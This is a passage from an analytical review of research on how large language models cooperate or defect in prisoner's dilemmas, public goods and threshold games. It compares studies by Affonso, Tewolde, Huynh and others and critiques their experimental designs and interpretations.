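| OpenAI | GPT-4o Mini 50%, GPT-4.1 Mini 39%, GPT-5 Mini 6%, GPT-5 Nano 1.5% | GPT-4.1 54%, GPT-5.3 23%, GPT-5.4 48% |
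| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash 8%, 2.5 Flash 29%, 3 Flash 57% | Gemini 3 Pro 56%, 3.1 Pro 36% |
| Anthropic | Claude Haiku 4.5 40% | Sonnet 4.5 69%, Opus 4.5 70%, Sonnet 4.6 71%, Opus 4.6 71.5% |

Among the smaller models, cooperation fell across OpenAI's generations and rose across Google's. Affonso emphasises these trends, but the larger models do not follow them. GPT-5.4 cooperated about as often as GPT-4o Mini, and Gemini 3.1 Pro cooperated less often than Gemini 3 Pro. The four larger Claude models cooperated at very similar rates, which fits Affonso's claim that the developer is the main predictor of cooperation, but OpenAI's models alone cover most of the range in the study.

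The extremes are also not quite comparable. Sixteen mostly smaller models played one another, copies of themselves and programmed strategies, five times per combination. The other nine, including Claude Opus 4.6, played only programmed strategies, once each. Opus 4.6 cooperated 93 percent of the time after its opponent had cooperated and 4.5 percent of the time after a defection, so its overall rate depends heavily on its opponents. They had cooperated in 72 percent of the preceding rounds, compared with 31 percent for GPT-5 Nano's opponents. If Opus had responded the same way but faced cooperation as rarely as GPT-5 Nano did, it would have cooperated about 32 percent of the time after the first round. That correction is too large, because Opus's own cooperation leads opponents that reciprocate to cooperate more. GPT-5 Nano cooperated only 2 percent of the time even after its opponent had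 cooperated, so a large difference remains with or without the correction.

### Which of these models earned the most they could?

A high cooperation rate in a repeated game may or may not lower a player's score. In Affonso's standard prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 3 points per round if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Against tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the player's previous move, a player who always cooperates scores 30 over ten rounds. A player who cooperates for nine rounds and defects in the tenth scores $9 \times 3 + 5 = 32$, which is the maximum, and one who always defects scores $5 + 9 \times 1 = 14$.

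GPT-5 Nano usually defected in every round, as backward induction prescribes for a game of known length. Against tit-for-tat, constant defection earns less than half of what a best-responder would. Against an opponent that always cooperates, it would earn 50 points, compared with 30 for constant cooperation. Many of the programmed opponents reciprocate in some form, so GPT-5 Nano was often far from the best response, even though of all the models, its play looks closest to Nash equilibrium.

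The last round is a cleaner test, because the cooperative action is dominated in that round in eight of Affonso's ten cooperation games. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in 54 percent of cases in round nine and never in round ten. GPT-4.1 fell from 47 percent to 1.5 percent. These models play the best response to a reciprocator almost exactly. Economists have also shown that cooperating until near the end can be rational for two selfish players if each thinks the other might be a reciprocator.

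Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 57 percent of the time in the last round, about as often as in round nine. People usually cooperate 10 to 20 percent of the time at that point. Affonso suggests that these models treat cooperation as valuable in itself, and notes that they mention fairness and mutual benefit in their written reasons. A simpler description, based on how Opus replied to cooperation and defection, is that it kept reciprocating and ignored the end of the game. If its opponent cooperated in the final round of the standard game, Opus would then score 2 points less than it would have by defecting. Affonso accepts that the models may simply not have applied backward induction.

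Three older models behaved more like GPT-4.1. Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025) report in *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* that GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Mistral Large shifted towards defection at the end of ten-round games.

### Does reasoning make models free-ride?

Before these two studies, reasoning was the most discussed explanation for differences in cooperation. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had seven copies of a model play a public goods game for 15 rounds. In each round, an agent chose between two groups, received 20 tokens, and decided how many to put into its group's pool, which the experimenters multiplied by 1.6 and divided equally. In one of the groups, members could also spend a token to give another member one token or to take away three. The prompt did not state a goal. The experimenters counted a contribution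 of 5 tokens or fewer as free-riding.

| | Average contribution, of 20 | Free-riding |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% |
| o3-mini, high reasoning | 12.6 | 30% |
| o3-mini, medium | 11.1 | 0% |
| o3-mini, low | 9.3 | 7% |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 51% |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69% |

The last five rows are reasoning models, and each contributed less than every conventional model. o1-mini wrote in one round that "contributing 0 tokens allows me to maximize my own payoff". This is correct in a group of seven without sanctions, since a contributed token returns only 0.23 tokens to its owner. But when all seven agents reason this way, they earn less as a group. o1-mini's agents earned an average of 39.8 tokens a round, compared with 46.8 for Llama's. Tewolde and colleagues cite another study from 2025, *Spontaneous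 giving and calculated greed in language models* by Li and Shirado, as also finding that reasoning models tend towards free-riding and self-interest.

Reasoning may not be the cause. o3-mini contributed more on average at higher reasoning settings, although the result for the high setting comes from a single run, as does the result for o1-preview. At the medium setting, the agents never free-rode and mostly contributed about half of their endowment. The conventional and reasoning models also differ in many other ways, including who made them and how.

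In Affonso's data, two models cooperated about as often with reasoning switched on as with it switched off. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 39 percent of the time with reasoning and 40 percent without, and Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 27 percent of the time with reasoning and 29 percent without. In the one-shot games of Tewolde and colleagues, Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3 defected without any reasoning mode. Tewolde and colleagues suspect that developers now train all their models on written reasoning produced by earlier ones. If so, a model could have learned during training to look for the dominant action, and could do so without deliberating.

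### A tournament against 240 strategies

In 1980 the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran a repeated prisoner's dilemma tournament for programs submitted by researchers, which tit-for-tat won. Singh, Radhakrishna and Gulwani (2025), in *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models*, entered language models against 240 strategies from that tournament and later work. Games either lasted 50 rounds or had a 5 percent chance of ending after each round, and each pairing played 20 times. Singh and colleagues report that the models did at least as well as the best classical strategies. They tended to cooperate first, retaliate against defection and sometimes forgive it.

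This would be good evidence of effective play if the report were more reliable. Singh and colleagues do not name the models, and only ten people took part. They also contradict themselves, writing in one place that the models adapted to a change in the opponent's strategy faster than people did and in another that the models adapted more slowly.

Part of their evidence is a count of wins, which is a poor guide to payoffs. Under the payoffs they use, an agent that always defects beats tit-for-tat by 54 points to 49 over 50 rounds, but two cooperators would score 150 each. Tit-for-tat can never outscore its opponent in a match, yet it won Axelrod's tournament by collecting points from many partners.

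### How both results can hold

Four differences between these experiments bear on how often the models cooperated.

| | Rounds | Goal in the prompt | Names of the actions | Newest models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tewolde and colleagues | One, or open-ended | Maximise own points | Neutral codes | GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash |
| Affonso | Ten in most games, known | None | Neutral letters | GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 |
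| Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues | 15 | None | Contribution to a project | o3-mini |
| Singh and colleagues | 50, or open-ended | None in the printed part | Cooperate and defect | Not named |

Most of the apparent conflict comes from whether the models play once or repeatedly. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash defected when Tewolde and colleagues had them play once. When they played repeatedly, with the same instruction to maximise their own points, each averaged about 1.8 points a round in the prisoner's dilemma, where steady mutual cooperation would have earned 2. Even agents that care only about points would therefore be expected to cooperate at the high rates Affonso found for these models, as long as they expect their partners to reciprocate.

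The prospect of future rounds cannot explain cooperation in the last round. Claude Sonnet 4.5 cooperated in 32 percent of Affonso's final rounds, although the last round has the same structure as a one-shot game, in which it almost always defected. One possible reason is that the prompt did not tell the model to maximise points, so it may have pursued something else. Another is that the prompt included the record of nine earlier rounds, which may have led the model to carry on as before. Separating the two explanations would require changing only the stated goal. Affonso planned such a condition but did not run it at scale. Leaving out the goal does not always produce cooperation, since o1-mini treated its own payoff as the goal without being told to.

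Affonso, like Tewolde and colleagues, used neutral names for the actions, so the wording of the prompt probably explains little of the difference between their results. Wording does make the other two studies harder to compare with them. Singh and colleagues told the models that they were playing an iterated prisoner's dilemma, which the models will have read about in training. Huynh and colleagues ran their games in English and Vietnamese and found that changing the language sometimes affected play as much as changing the model. The payoffs were the same in both languages, so an agent that responded only to payoffs would have played the same way in each.

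Since GPT-4o, models from every developer tested have moved towards defection in one-shot dilemmas. In repeated games, newer models do not consistently cooperate more or less than older ones, and cooperation rates can differ by 20 points or more between consecutive versions from one developer. None of these studies tested a GPT-6 generation model, although Foster's matching pennies experiment included GPT-6 Luna. The one-shot result has held across enough developers to be a reasonable guess for newer models given the same instruction, but researchers would have to measure those models' cooperation rates in repeated games.

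## Is their cooperation a response to incentives or a default?

We cannot tell why a model cooperates from its cooperation rate alone. Suppose six copies of a model have to fill a common pool or risk losing their savings, and each copy pays exactly a sixth of the target. The model may be choosing its best response, given the risk and what the others will do, or it may split every target evenly, whatever the risk. Its contributions would be the same in either case. Self-play, in which copies of one model fill every seat, cannot separate these explanations, because a model that follows a fixed rule then plays only against others following the same rule. Experimenters have to change the game so that the best response changes, and see whether the model's choice changes too. If the choice stays nearly the same, the cooperation is a default, whatever its cause.

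### A game with a tipping point

Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) ran this test in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, using a game that Manfred Milinski and colleagues introduced in 2008 to study cooperation on climate change. Six players start with 40 units each. In each of ten rounds, every player puts 0, 2 or 4 units into a shared pool and then sees what everyone else put in. If the pool holds at least 120 units at the end, the players keep what they have left. If it falls short, all six lose everything with probability $p$. An equal split of the target, which Huynh and colleagues call the fair share, is 20 units per player, or 2 per round.

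Suppose the pool reaches exactly 120 and one player has paid $x$, so that $40 - x$ remains. By paying nothing, that player would have made the pool miss the target and kept all 40 units with probability $1 - p$. Paying $x$ is therefore a best response only if

$$40 - x \ge 40(1-p), \quad\text{that is,}\quad x \le 40p .$$

Six players who each pay at most $40p$ can raise at most $240p$, so no equilibrium reaches the target of 120 when $p < 1/2$. When $p \ge 1/2$, splitting the target equally is an equilibrium. The players keep 120 units between them if they just reach the target and $240(1-p)$ on average if nobody pays, so the group also does better by reaching it when $p > 1/2$. Nobody paying is still an equilibrium whenever $p < 1$, because a single player can add only 40 units, which is too few to reach the target.

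At high risk, a best-responder's choice therefore depends on its expectations. That ambiguity disappears in two situations. One is when $p = 0$, because missing the target then carries no penalty. The other is late in a game, if the pool already holds 120 units or can no longer reach that total. In both situations a contribution lowers the contributor's payoff and helps nobody, so neither caution nor generosity can explain it.

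### Paying when there is no risk

Huynh and colleagues tested one model from each of five developers: GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, Grok 4.20 and Qwen3-235B, the last two in versions without a reasoning mode. Each model played ten games with copies of itself at each of eleven risk levels from 0 to 1. The basic prompt described the pool as a "climate account", stated that the group's contributions "must" reach 120, contained two hints at an equal split and did not include a goal for the player.

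Four of the models contributed about 18 to 21 units at every positive risk level, and their averages above and below the tipping point differed by at most 0.2 units. Grok contributed 29 to 40 units, but the amount did not consistently rise or fall with the risk. In Milinski's original experiment, human groups reached the target in half of their games at 90 percent risk and in none at 10 percent.

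Every model except Luna also paid when there was no risk. To find out why, Huynh and colleagues first replaced the loaded words with neutral ones. They then opened the neutral prompt by telling the player that "the only thing that matters to you is your own final cash payoff". The table gives the average units paid per player, out of 40.

| | No risk, basic prompt | No risk, neutral words | No risk, goal stated | 10% risk, goal stated | 90% risk, goal stated |
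|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 18.0 | 0.3 | 19.8 | 20.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 19.9 | 1.4 | 20.2 | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 7.7 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 18.1 | 4.8 | 6.4 | 10.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 39.8 | 36.7 | 36.7 | 38.7 |
| Best for the group | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 |

Neutral wording changed little, so the references to climate and disaster were not the main cause. Stating a goal in the prompt nearly eliminated Claude's and Gemini's contributions at zero risk. Both models can evidently identify a pointless payment, but they still made such payments under the basic prompt. Huynh and colleagues used one phrasing of the goal and did not test a goal of helping the group, so the result may come from giving the models any explicit objective or from giving them a selfish one.

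Even with the goal stated, Claude and Gemini paid the full fair share at 10 percent risk, where paying nothing leaves 36 units on average and the fair share leaves 20. Strong risk aversion could explain this. In a standard model, a player values final wealth $w$ at $w^{1-\gamma}/(1-\gamma)$, where a larger $\gamma$ means more aversion to risk. For $\gamma$ below 1, such a player prefers a certain 20 units to a 90 percent chance of 40 when

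$$20^{1-\gamma} \ge 0.9 \times 40^{1-\gamma},$$

which holds from $\gamma \approx 0.85$. From $\gamma = 1$ upwards, any positive risk of ending with nothing is enough to make the player pay. The flat contributions at positive risk are therefore weaker evidence of a default than the contributions at zero risk, which no degree of risk aversion can justify.

Luna was the only model that contributed little when the risk was low and the fair share when it was high. Its contributions at 10 percent risk, 7.7 units per player, were still wasted because none of its ten groups reached the target.

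Huynh and colleagues also deleted the two hints at an equal split from the basic prompt. No model contributed noticeably less without them. The hints had been holding down contributions from two models. After the deletion, Qwen contributed 34.7 units instead of 18.4, and Grok contributed all 40.

### Correct answers, unchanged play

To check whether the models could compare the options, Huynh and colleagues repeated some games with the basic prompt and put questions to one player in separate calls. All five models answered every question about the rules correctly. A harder question was whether a player earns more on average by paying 2 every round and reaching the target or by paying nothing and missing it. Claude was right every time, Gemini 99 percent of the time and Luna 84 percent.

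These three models changed their answers with the risk but not their play. Early in games at 10 percent risk, 97 percent of their answers were that paying nothing earns more. Yet they paid an average of 20.1 units in those games, compared with 20.3 at 90 percent risk. Neither Qwen's answers nor its play changed with the risk. In all 90 answers it chose paying nothing, even at 90 percent risk, where that option leaves 4 units on average and the other leaves 20.

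The mismatch need not be a mistake. The basic prompt contained no instruction to earn as much as possible, and a very cautious player could give the correct answer and still pay. The question also spelled out both plans and their results, whereas for a move the player was only asked to decide. Huynh and colleagues suggest that the player may calculate when asked a question but follow a habit when asked to act. They cannot confirm this because their data contain only choices.

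There is evidence of a similar gap in other games. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) covers open-weight models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and gpt-oss families in repeated matrix games, simplified poker and a game called The Chameleon. The models often failed to choose the action with the highest expected payoff given their own beliefs, whether they stated those beliefs or the researchers read them from the models' internal activity. This was partly because the models preferred actions labelled with particular letters. Pushing the internal activity towards a different belief had only a weak effect on the final action, and putting the beliefs in the prompt did not consistently improve play.

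Fan and colleagues saw this failure in GPT-3.5, which forecast its opponent's behavior correctly and then ignored the forecast. A best-responder's choices must follow from its beliefs, so a correct forecast or a correct answer about payoffs is poor evidence that a language model will best-respond.

### Programmed partners

To identify the best response, an experimenter has to know what the other players will do. Huynh and colleagues therefore had each model play with five programmed players, at risks from 10 to 90 percent and again with the basic prompt. The programmed players either paid a fixed amount each round (0, 2 or 4) or moved towards the group's average, which in practice also meant paying 2 every round.

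If its partners pay nothing, the model's best response is to pay nothing too, because the pool cannot exceed 40 units and the target is 120. Paying nothing is also best if its partners always pay 4, because they contribute 200 units between them. If they always pay 2, they contribute 100 units, and the model should supply the missing 20 if the risk is above one half and pay nothing if it is below.

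The models played optimally in 186 of 1,000 games, and in all of them the optimum was the fair share. Every model paid something in every game. A program that paid 2 in every round, regardless of the risk or its partners, would have been optimal in 300 games, because paying 20 in total is a best response to the partners who pay 2 when the risk is 50, 70 or 90 percent.

Exact optimality is a harsh standard, because the models weren't told that their partners were programmed, and a sensible player might pay for a few rounds to see how the others respond. A fairer test is whether models keep paying once the outcome can no longer change. With partners who always pay 0 or always pay 4, the outcome was usually fixed after round six. The table gives the average units a model paid before and after that point.

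| | After, partners pay 0 | After, partners pay 4 | Before, partners pay 0 | Before, partners pay 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 0.0 | 8.5 | 4.5 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 0.2 | 0.0 | 13.6 | 10.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 7.7 | 14.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 12.1 | 8.1 | 17.8 | 12.3 |
| Grok 4.20 | 11.1 | 16.2 | 19.6 | 16.7 |

Claude, Gemini and Luna almost stopped contributing once it was pointless, while Qwen and Grok continued. The prompt listed every past contribution but not the pool's total, so Huynh and colleagues acknowledge that some of these contributions may be due to addition errors. Such errors cannot explain why Qwen and Grok also contributed at zero risk, where the total does not matter.

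Three of the five models thus have a default that they abandon when the history makes paying useless. When partners paid fixed amounts, the type of partner accounted for 69 to 92 percent of the variation in payments for every model except Grok. Risk, including its interaction with the type of partner, accounted for at most 5 percent, whereas it would have accounted for half for an exact best-responder in the same games. Grok's payments depended mostly on its own first move, which it tended to repeat.

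Qwen's last-round play shows why it helps to test a model with programmed partners as well as in self-play. In self-play, Qwen's players each paid 2 units in each of the first nine rounds and then almost always paid nothing in the last. Their groups usually had 108 units before the last round and reached the target in only 2 of 110 games. Skipping the last payment is a best response for a player who correctly expects the five copies to skip it too, because paying would waste 2 units. But Qwen also skipped it when playing with five programmed players who had paid 2 in every earlier round, and missed the target by exactly 2 units in 47 of 50 games. At 90 percent risk, a player in that position keeps 20 units by paying and an average of 2.2 by skipping. Qwen's last-round defection therefore seems to be a habit tied to the round number, whereas in Affonso's games defecting in the last round was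 the best response to a reciprocator.

These results come from one game, played in English ten times per condition. The models are the kind a company might deploy in large numbers, and Huynh and colleagues do not extend their conclusions to language models in general.

### Selection can imitate strategy

Even if individual models do not adapt, competition between them might favour those whose default behaviour suits the circumstances. Huynh and colleagues put every pair of models together in groups of six and used the measured payoffs to simulate a population in which agents tend to copy those that earn more.

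The winner depended on the size of the population. In a population of six, all players are in one group and share the same pool and lottery, so those who contribute less end up with more. Qwen, which tended to skip the last contribution, received the most weight at every risk level Huynh and colleagues tested. At 90 percent risk, the selected population reached the target 47 percent of the time, compared with 76 percent for a model picked at random. In a population of 30 that formed groups at random, Gemini received almost all the weight at 50 and 90 percent risk, and its groups always reached the target. Qwen still won at 10 percent risk. The results depended on the strength of selection and on which models were available.

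Gemini contributed exactly 2 units in every round in 99.7 percent of its self-play seats, across all levels of risk. In the large population at 90 percent risk, six players who contribute this amount are in a Nash equilibrium that is also best for the group. But with the same prompt, these agents would contribute just as much to prevent a loss that had no chance of happening. A population can therefore reach equilibrium through selection even if its members ignore the incentive that makes their play an equilibrium.

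### Cooperation that depends on a word

Renaming the actions in a game without changing the payoffs should not change how a best-responder plays. In *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026) tested this on four older open models and also examined the internals of three of them. Two copies of a model played 50 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs as in Affonso's study, each prompted to maximise its own total payoff.

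They measured play by its Nash distance. Let $\mu_A$ and $\mu_B$ be the frequencies with which the two players used each action, and $\mathcal{E}$ the set of equilibria. The distance is

$$d = \min_{(\sigma_A,\sigma_B)\in\mathcal{E}} \sqrt{\lVert \mu_A - \sigma_A\rVert^2 + \lVert \mu_B - \sigma_B\rVert^2}\,.$$

If the players of a prisoner's dilemma cooperate at rates $a$ and $b$, the score is $\sqrt{2a^2 + 2b^2}$, which is 0 when both always defect and 2 when both always cooperate. When asked for a one-word answer, the three larger models scored 2.00 in every run, while the smallest, Llama 3 8B, scored 0.04.

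The score of 2.00 measures distance from the equilibrium of a single round, so Lekeas and Stamatopoulos overstate it when they describe it as a complete failure to play Nash. The prompt described many rounds without specifying a last one, so steady cooperation could itself be an equilibrium of the repeated game. The larger models also defected almost throughout when paired with Llama 3 8B, which defected, as a reciprocator would.

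Changes in the wording provide better evidence. The table gives the first player's cooperation rate as the description becomes less familiar.

| | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 70B | Qwen2.5 32B | Qwen2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt names the prisoner's dilemma | 2% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Neutral description, actions still Cooperate and Defect | 51% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Neutral description, actions Circle and Square | 72% | 52% | 36% | 47% |

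The larger models no longer cooperated fully once neutral labels replaced the words "Cooperate" and "Defect". The smallest model had seemed to play the Nash equilibrium, but it stopped at an earlier step, when the prompt no longer named the game, so it probably wasn't working from the payoffs either. The pattern has exceptions. When Lekeas and Stamatopoulos made Qwen2.5 72B always give its most likely answer, it cooperated in every round under the neutral labels too.

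The best-response model could still hold if the labels change what a player expects. A player who sees an action called "Cooperate" may reasonably expect the partner to choose it, and in an open-ended game that expectation can make cooperation a best response. The label test does not rule this out, because in self-play the partner sees the same labels. But it does show that the payoffs alone do not predict what these models do. The labels also cannot explain cooperation in general, since Affonso's newer models cooperated at high rates when the actions were named only with letters.

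### A late shift inside the network

Lekeas and Stamatopoulos also looked for where in the models the choice takes shape. A language model passes its input through a stack of layers, each updating a long list of numbers. A technique called the logit lens converts those numbers into word probabilities after each layer, as though that layer were the last.

The first 24 of Llama 3 8B's 32 layers favoured "Defect". The probability of "Cooperate" then rose to 95 percent near the end, before the last layer lowered it to 39 percent. In Llama 3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B, it also rose late, to 97 percent, but ended higher, at 82 and 59 percent. Llama 3 8B did not show the late rise when the options had neutral labels. The late rise was stronger in the version of that model that had not yet been trained to follow instructions, so training the model to be a helpful assistant did not create it.

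They also changed the smallest model's choice directly. Fixing the strength of one internal direction at a single layer raised the probability of cooperating from zero to 92.5 percent, and the model still produced fluent text. This is good evidence that the direction influences the choice in that model. It may not be the only or main direction that does, because repeating the extraction on new prompts gave an almost unrelated direction with little effect.

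The evidence on larger models is weaker. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos write that the size of the final correction matches how cooperative each model is when it reasons step by step, but their own behavioural results contradict this. Llama 3 70B had the most cooperative final value of the three models, yet it almost always defected when it reasoned first.

Removing the familiar words ended the steady cooperation but did not reveal a general ability to find equilibria. In 48 randomly generated games with neutral labels, play came within 0.1 of an equilibrium in 42 percent of games for Qwen2.5 72B and in none for Llama 3 70B. The title's phrase "suppresses Nash play" also implies that the models would otherwise play Nash, which these results do not show in general.

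### Equilibrium frequencies without strategy

Nash distance can also make play look more strategic than it is. In matching pennies, the point of choosing heads half the time is to be unpredictable. When Lekeas and Stamatopoulos made the three larger models always give their most likely answer, the two copies of each model settled into alternating between heads and tails in step. Each copy chose heads in half of the rounds, so the distance was zero. But their coins matched, and for two of the models, the player who wins on a match won all 50 rounds.

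The losing player could have won every remaining round by breaking the pattern once and then continuing to alternate. It never did this, even though it had the full history and knew its own payoffs. Foster's result for Gemma 4, which matched the equilibrium mix by always picking the first-listed action, has the same weakness. How often a player takes each action doesn't show whether it is best-responding, because that depends on when it takes each one and on what the opponent is doing at the time.

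### Do agents respond to their neighbours?

Experiments on networks give players several partners at once and let researchers vary who meets whom. *Static network structure cannot stabilize cooperation among Large Language Model agents* (Han, Battu and colleagues, 2024) repeated a human experiment with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 as the players. Each agent had two, four or six neighbours in a ring. In every round, an agent either spent 10 points per neighbour to give each one a larger benefit, or did nothing.

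People in the original experiment kept cooperating when the ratio of benefit to cost exceeded the number of neighbours. GPT-3.5 cooperated about half the time in every condition. GPT-4 responded somewhat to the benefit and the number of neighbours, but it cooperated more when its neighbours changed at random than when they stayed the same. This is the reverse of what we'd expect from an agent that cares about its own points, because only a neighbour who stays can return a favour.

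Han and colleagues conclude that the models hardly adapt to their social surroundings, but another of their tests shows some adaptation. They gave one agent four cooperative neighbours and replaced them in stages until three of the four were defectors. GPT-4 and a Claude model cooperated at a high rate at first and almost never by the end. These agents did not adjust to a stable network, but they reacted to what their neighbours had just done. The prompt also told them to pretend to be human, so the results may partly reflect what the models have learned about people.

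In *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026) compared nine open-weight models with people who had played on large networks. They named the actions after colours to make the game harder to recognise. Llama 4 came closest to the human results. On a grid of 625 players, it cooperated 29 percent of the time, against 37 percent for people, and in both cases cooperation fell early and then levelled off.

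The resemblance did not extend to individual choices. Llama 4's agents differed from one another much less than people did, and they often reacted more strongly to cooperative neighbours. So GPT-3.5's weak response to its neighbours does not generalise to all language models. Strong reactions are not evidence of best response, though, because a player can react strongly either by copying its neighbours or by calculating the value of their future cooperation.

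### Which designs can identify a best response?

An experiment can show that an agent is best-responding only if the best response differs from what the agent would probably do by default. In the games of Huynh and colleagues, we can predict exactly what a player would do if it maximised its own average payoff, and what it would do if it always paid its fair share.

| Situation | Payoff-maximiser pays | Fair-share rule pays |
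|---|---|---|
| Partners pay 2, risk 90% | 20 | 20 |
| Partners pay 2, risk 10% | 0 | 20 |
| No risk | 0 | 20 |
| Outcome can no longer change | 0 from then on | 2 per remaining round |

In the first row, the usual test of cooperation, the two players look identical. The second row separates them, although a very cautious payoff-seeker would also pay 20 units there. Interpreting the last two rows requires no assumption about attitudes to risk or beliefs about the other players. These rows can reveal a default, but stopping when payment is pointless is too easy a test to show that a model best-responds in general. To show that, a model would have to both raise and lower its payments as the best response changes with the risk and the partners, and keep doing so when the experimenter renames the actions.

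The prompt also has to state the goal, because otherwise an agent that contributes too much may have a goal other than making money. Huynh and colleagues stated the goal only in self-play, and used only the basic prompt in games with programmed partners. The 186 optimal games therefore measure how the models play without a stated goal. In self-play, Claude and Gemini stopped contributing at zero risk once the prompt stated the goal. Running the same programmed partners with the goal stated would test whether these two models can also find the best response when it depends on the risk.

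## Can concern for others or expected similarity explain cooperation?

In the standard theory, a player maximises its own payoff and treats the other players' choices as fixed, which rules out cooperation in a one-shot dilemma. Cooperation can become the best choice if the agent cares about what the others earn, or if it expects players like itself to choose as it does. In both cases the agent still optimises, so both explanations keep much of the best-response model.

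### Caring about other players' payoffs

Suppose an agent values its own payoff plus $\theta$ times the other player's. In the prisoner's dilemma introduced earlier, cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 point and raises the other's by 2, so it changes this total by $2\theta - 1$. The agent therefore cooperates when $\theta \ge 1/2$, whatever it expects the other player to do.

The economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed a different kind of concern in 1999. In their model of inequity aversion, players dislike unequal outcomes. If player $i$ receives $x_i$ and player $j$ receives $x_j$, player $i$'s utility is

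$$U_i = x_i - \alpha \max(x_j - x_i, 0) - \beta \max(x_i - x_j, 0).$$

The envy parameter $\alpha$ measures how much the player minds earning less than the other player, and the guilt parameter $\beta$ how much it minds earning more. Against a cooperator, defecting is worth $3 - 3\beta$ and cooperating is worth 2, so a player with $\beta \ge 1/3$ would rather cooperate. Against a defector, cooperating is worth $-3\alpha$ and defecting is worth 1, so the same player defects. Inequity aversion therefore turns the prisoner's dilemma into something like a stag hunt, in which the best choice depends on what the player expects the other to do.

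Researchers usually estimate the two parameters from the ultimatum game, a version of Weibull's bargaining example in which the proposer can offer any split. *LLM economicus?* (2024) fitted the formula to models' play in 56 versions of the game and found more guilt and less envy than in people. *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) reports the same pattern for a Gemma model, with $\alpha = 0.454$ and $\beta = 0.542$. With those values, Gemma should cooperate in our prisoner's dilemma if it thinks the other player is at least 79 percent likely to cooperate.

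However, the estimate of envy is doubtful, because Gemma accepted every positive offer, while under the standard formula a responder with $\alpha = 0.454$ would reject any offer below 24 percent. Guilt is also hard to measure this way, because a purely selfish proposer will offer half if it thinks the responder would reject less. The dictator game removes that motive because the other player cannot reject the offer. Most people still give away between 10 and 50 percent in that game, according to *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (2018).

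People dislike inequality, and some also want to raise the total payoff. *From Outcome-Based to Language-Based Preferences* (2022) describes experiments in which some people made the outcome less equal to raise the total. Some later utility functions therefore include both motives.

### Two agents bidding for a resource

Jiayi Yao, Cong Chen and Baosen Zhang proposed a utility with both kinds of motive for language models in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*. Agent $i$, whose action is the number $x_i$, maximises

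$$V_i = \pi_i + \theta_i \sum_{j \ne i} \hat\pi_{i,j} - \frac{\gamma_i}{2} \sum_{j \ne i} (x_i - x_j)^2 .$$

Here $\pi_i$ is the agent's own payoff and $\hat\pi_{i,j}$ is its estimate of agent $j$'s payoff, which it weights by $\theta_i$. The last term penalizes the agent for acting differently from the others, with strength $\gamma_i$.

In one of their games, two agents bid for shares of a resource that each values at 2. Each agent receives a share in proportion to its bid and pays what it bid, so it earns

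$$\pi_i = \frac{2x_i}{x_i + x_j} - x_i .$$

When both agents bid $x$, raising one bid slightly gains $1/(2x)$ per unit of increase and costs 1. These are equal at $x = 0.5$, which is the Nash equilibrium because neither agent can gain by changing its bid. Each agent gets half of the resource, worth 1, and earns 0.5 after paying its bid. If both bid 0.1 instead, each still gets half but earns 0.9. Both are better off, but the outcome is unstable because either agent could earn 1.21 by raising its bid to about 0.35.

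Concern for the other agent can remove that temptation. If each agent values the other's payoff $\theta$ times as much as its own, both settle on bids of $0.5(1-\theta)$, and the closeness penalty is zero because the bids are equal. Bids of 0.1 therefore correspond to $\theta = 0.8$.

Agents built on Gemini Pro moved to low bids, but their prompt had recommended them. It said both sides would gain by lowering their bids together, set a "low-bid cooperation state" as the goal, and advised the agent to match low bids and punish high ones. One agent cited this advice in its written reasoning as the reason to keep its bid at 0.1. The result shows that the model can carry out a cooperative plan, but it is poor evidence that the model cares about the other agent's payoff. When Yao and colleagues told agents to maximise their payoff in the current round only, the agents' bids converged to the Nash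 equilibrium. When agents were told to maximise their total payoff over all rounds but given no advice, they changed their actions slowly and the result depended on where they started.

The second game was a Cournot market in which an agent that produces $x_i$ while the other produces $x_j$ earns $15x_i - x_i(x_i + x_j)$. At the Nash equilibrium, each produces 5 and earns 25. If each produces 3.75, each earns about 28.1. The agents began at 5 and reached 3.75 by the fifth round, which Yao and colleagues interpret as $\theta$ rising from 0 to 1. The agents produced more as the end approached, and in the last round an agent played its exact best response, which implies $\theta = 0$.

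An agent that cared about the other's payoff would have as much reason to cooperate in the last round as in any other. Yao and colleagues make the weight $\theta$ shrink as the share of rounds remaining falls and after any deviation by the opponent. This pattern looks more like selfish reciprocity than concern, since an agent that wants only its own points also cooperates while it has future gains to protect.

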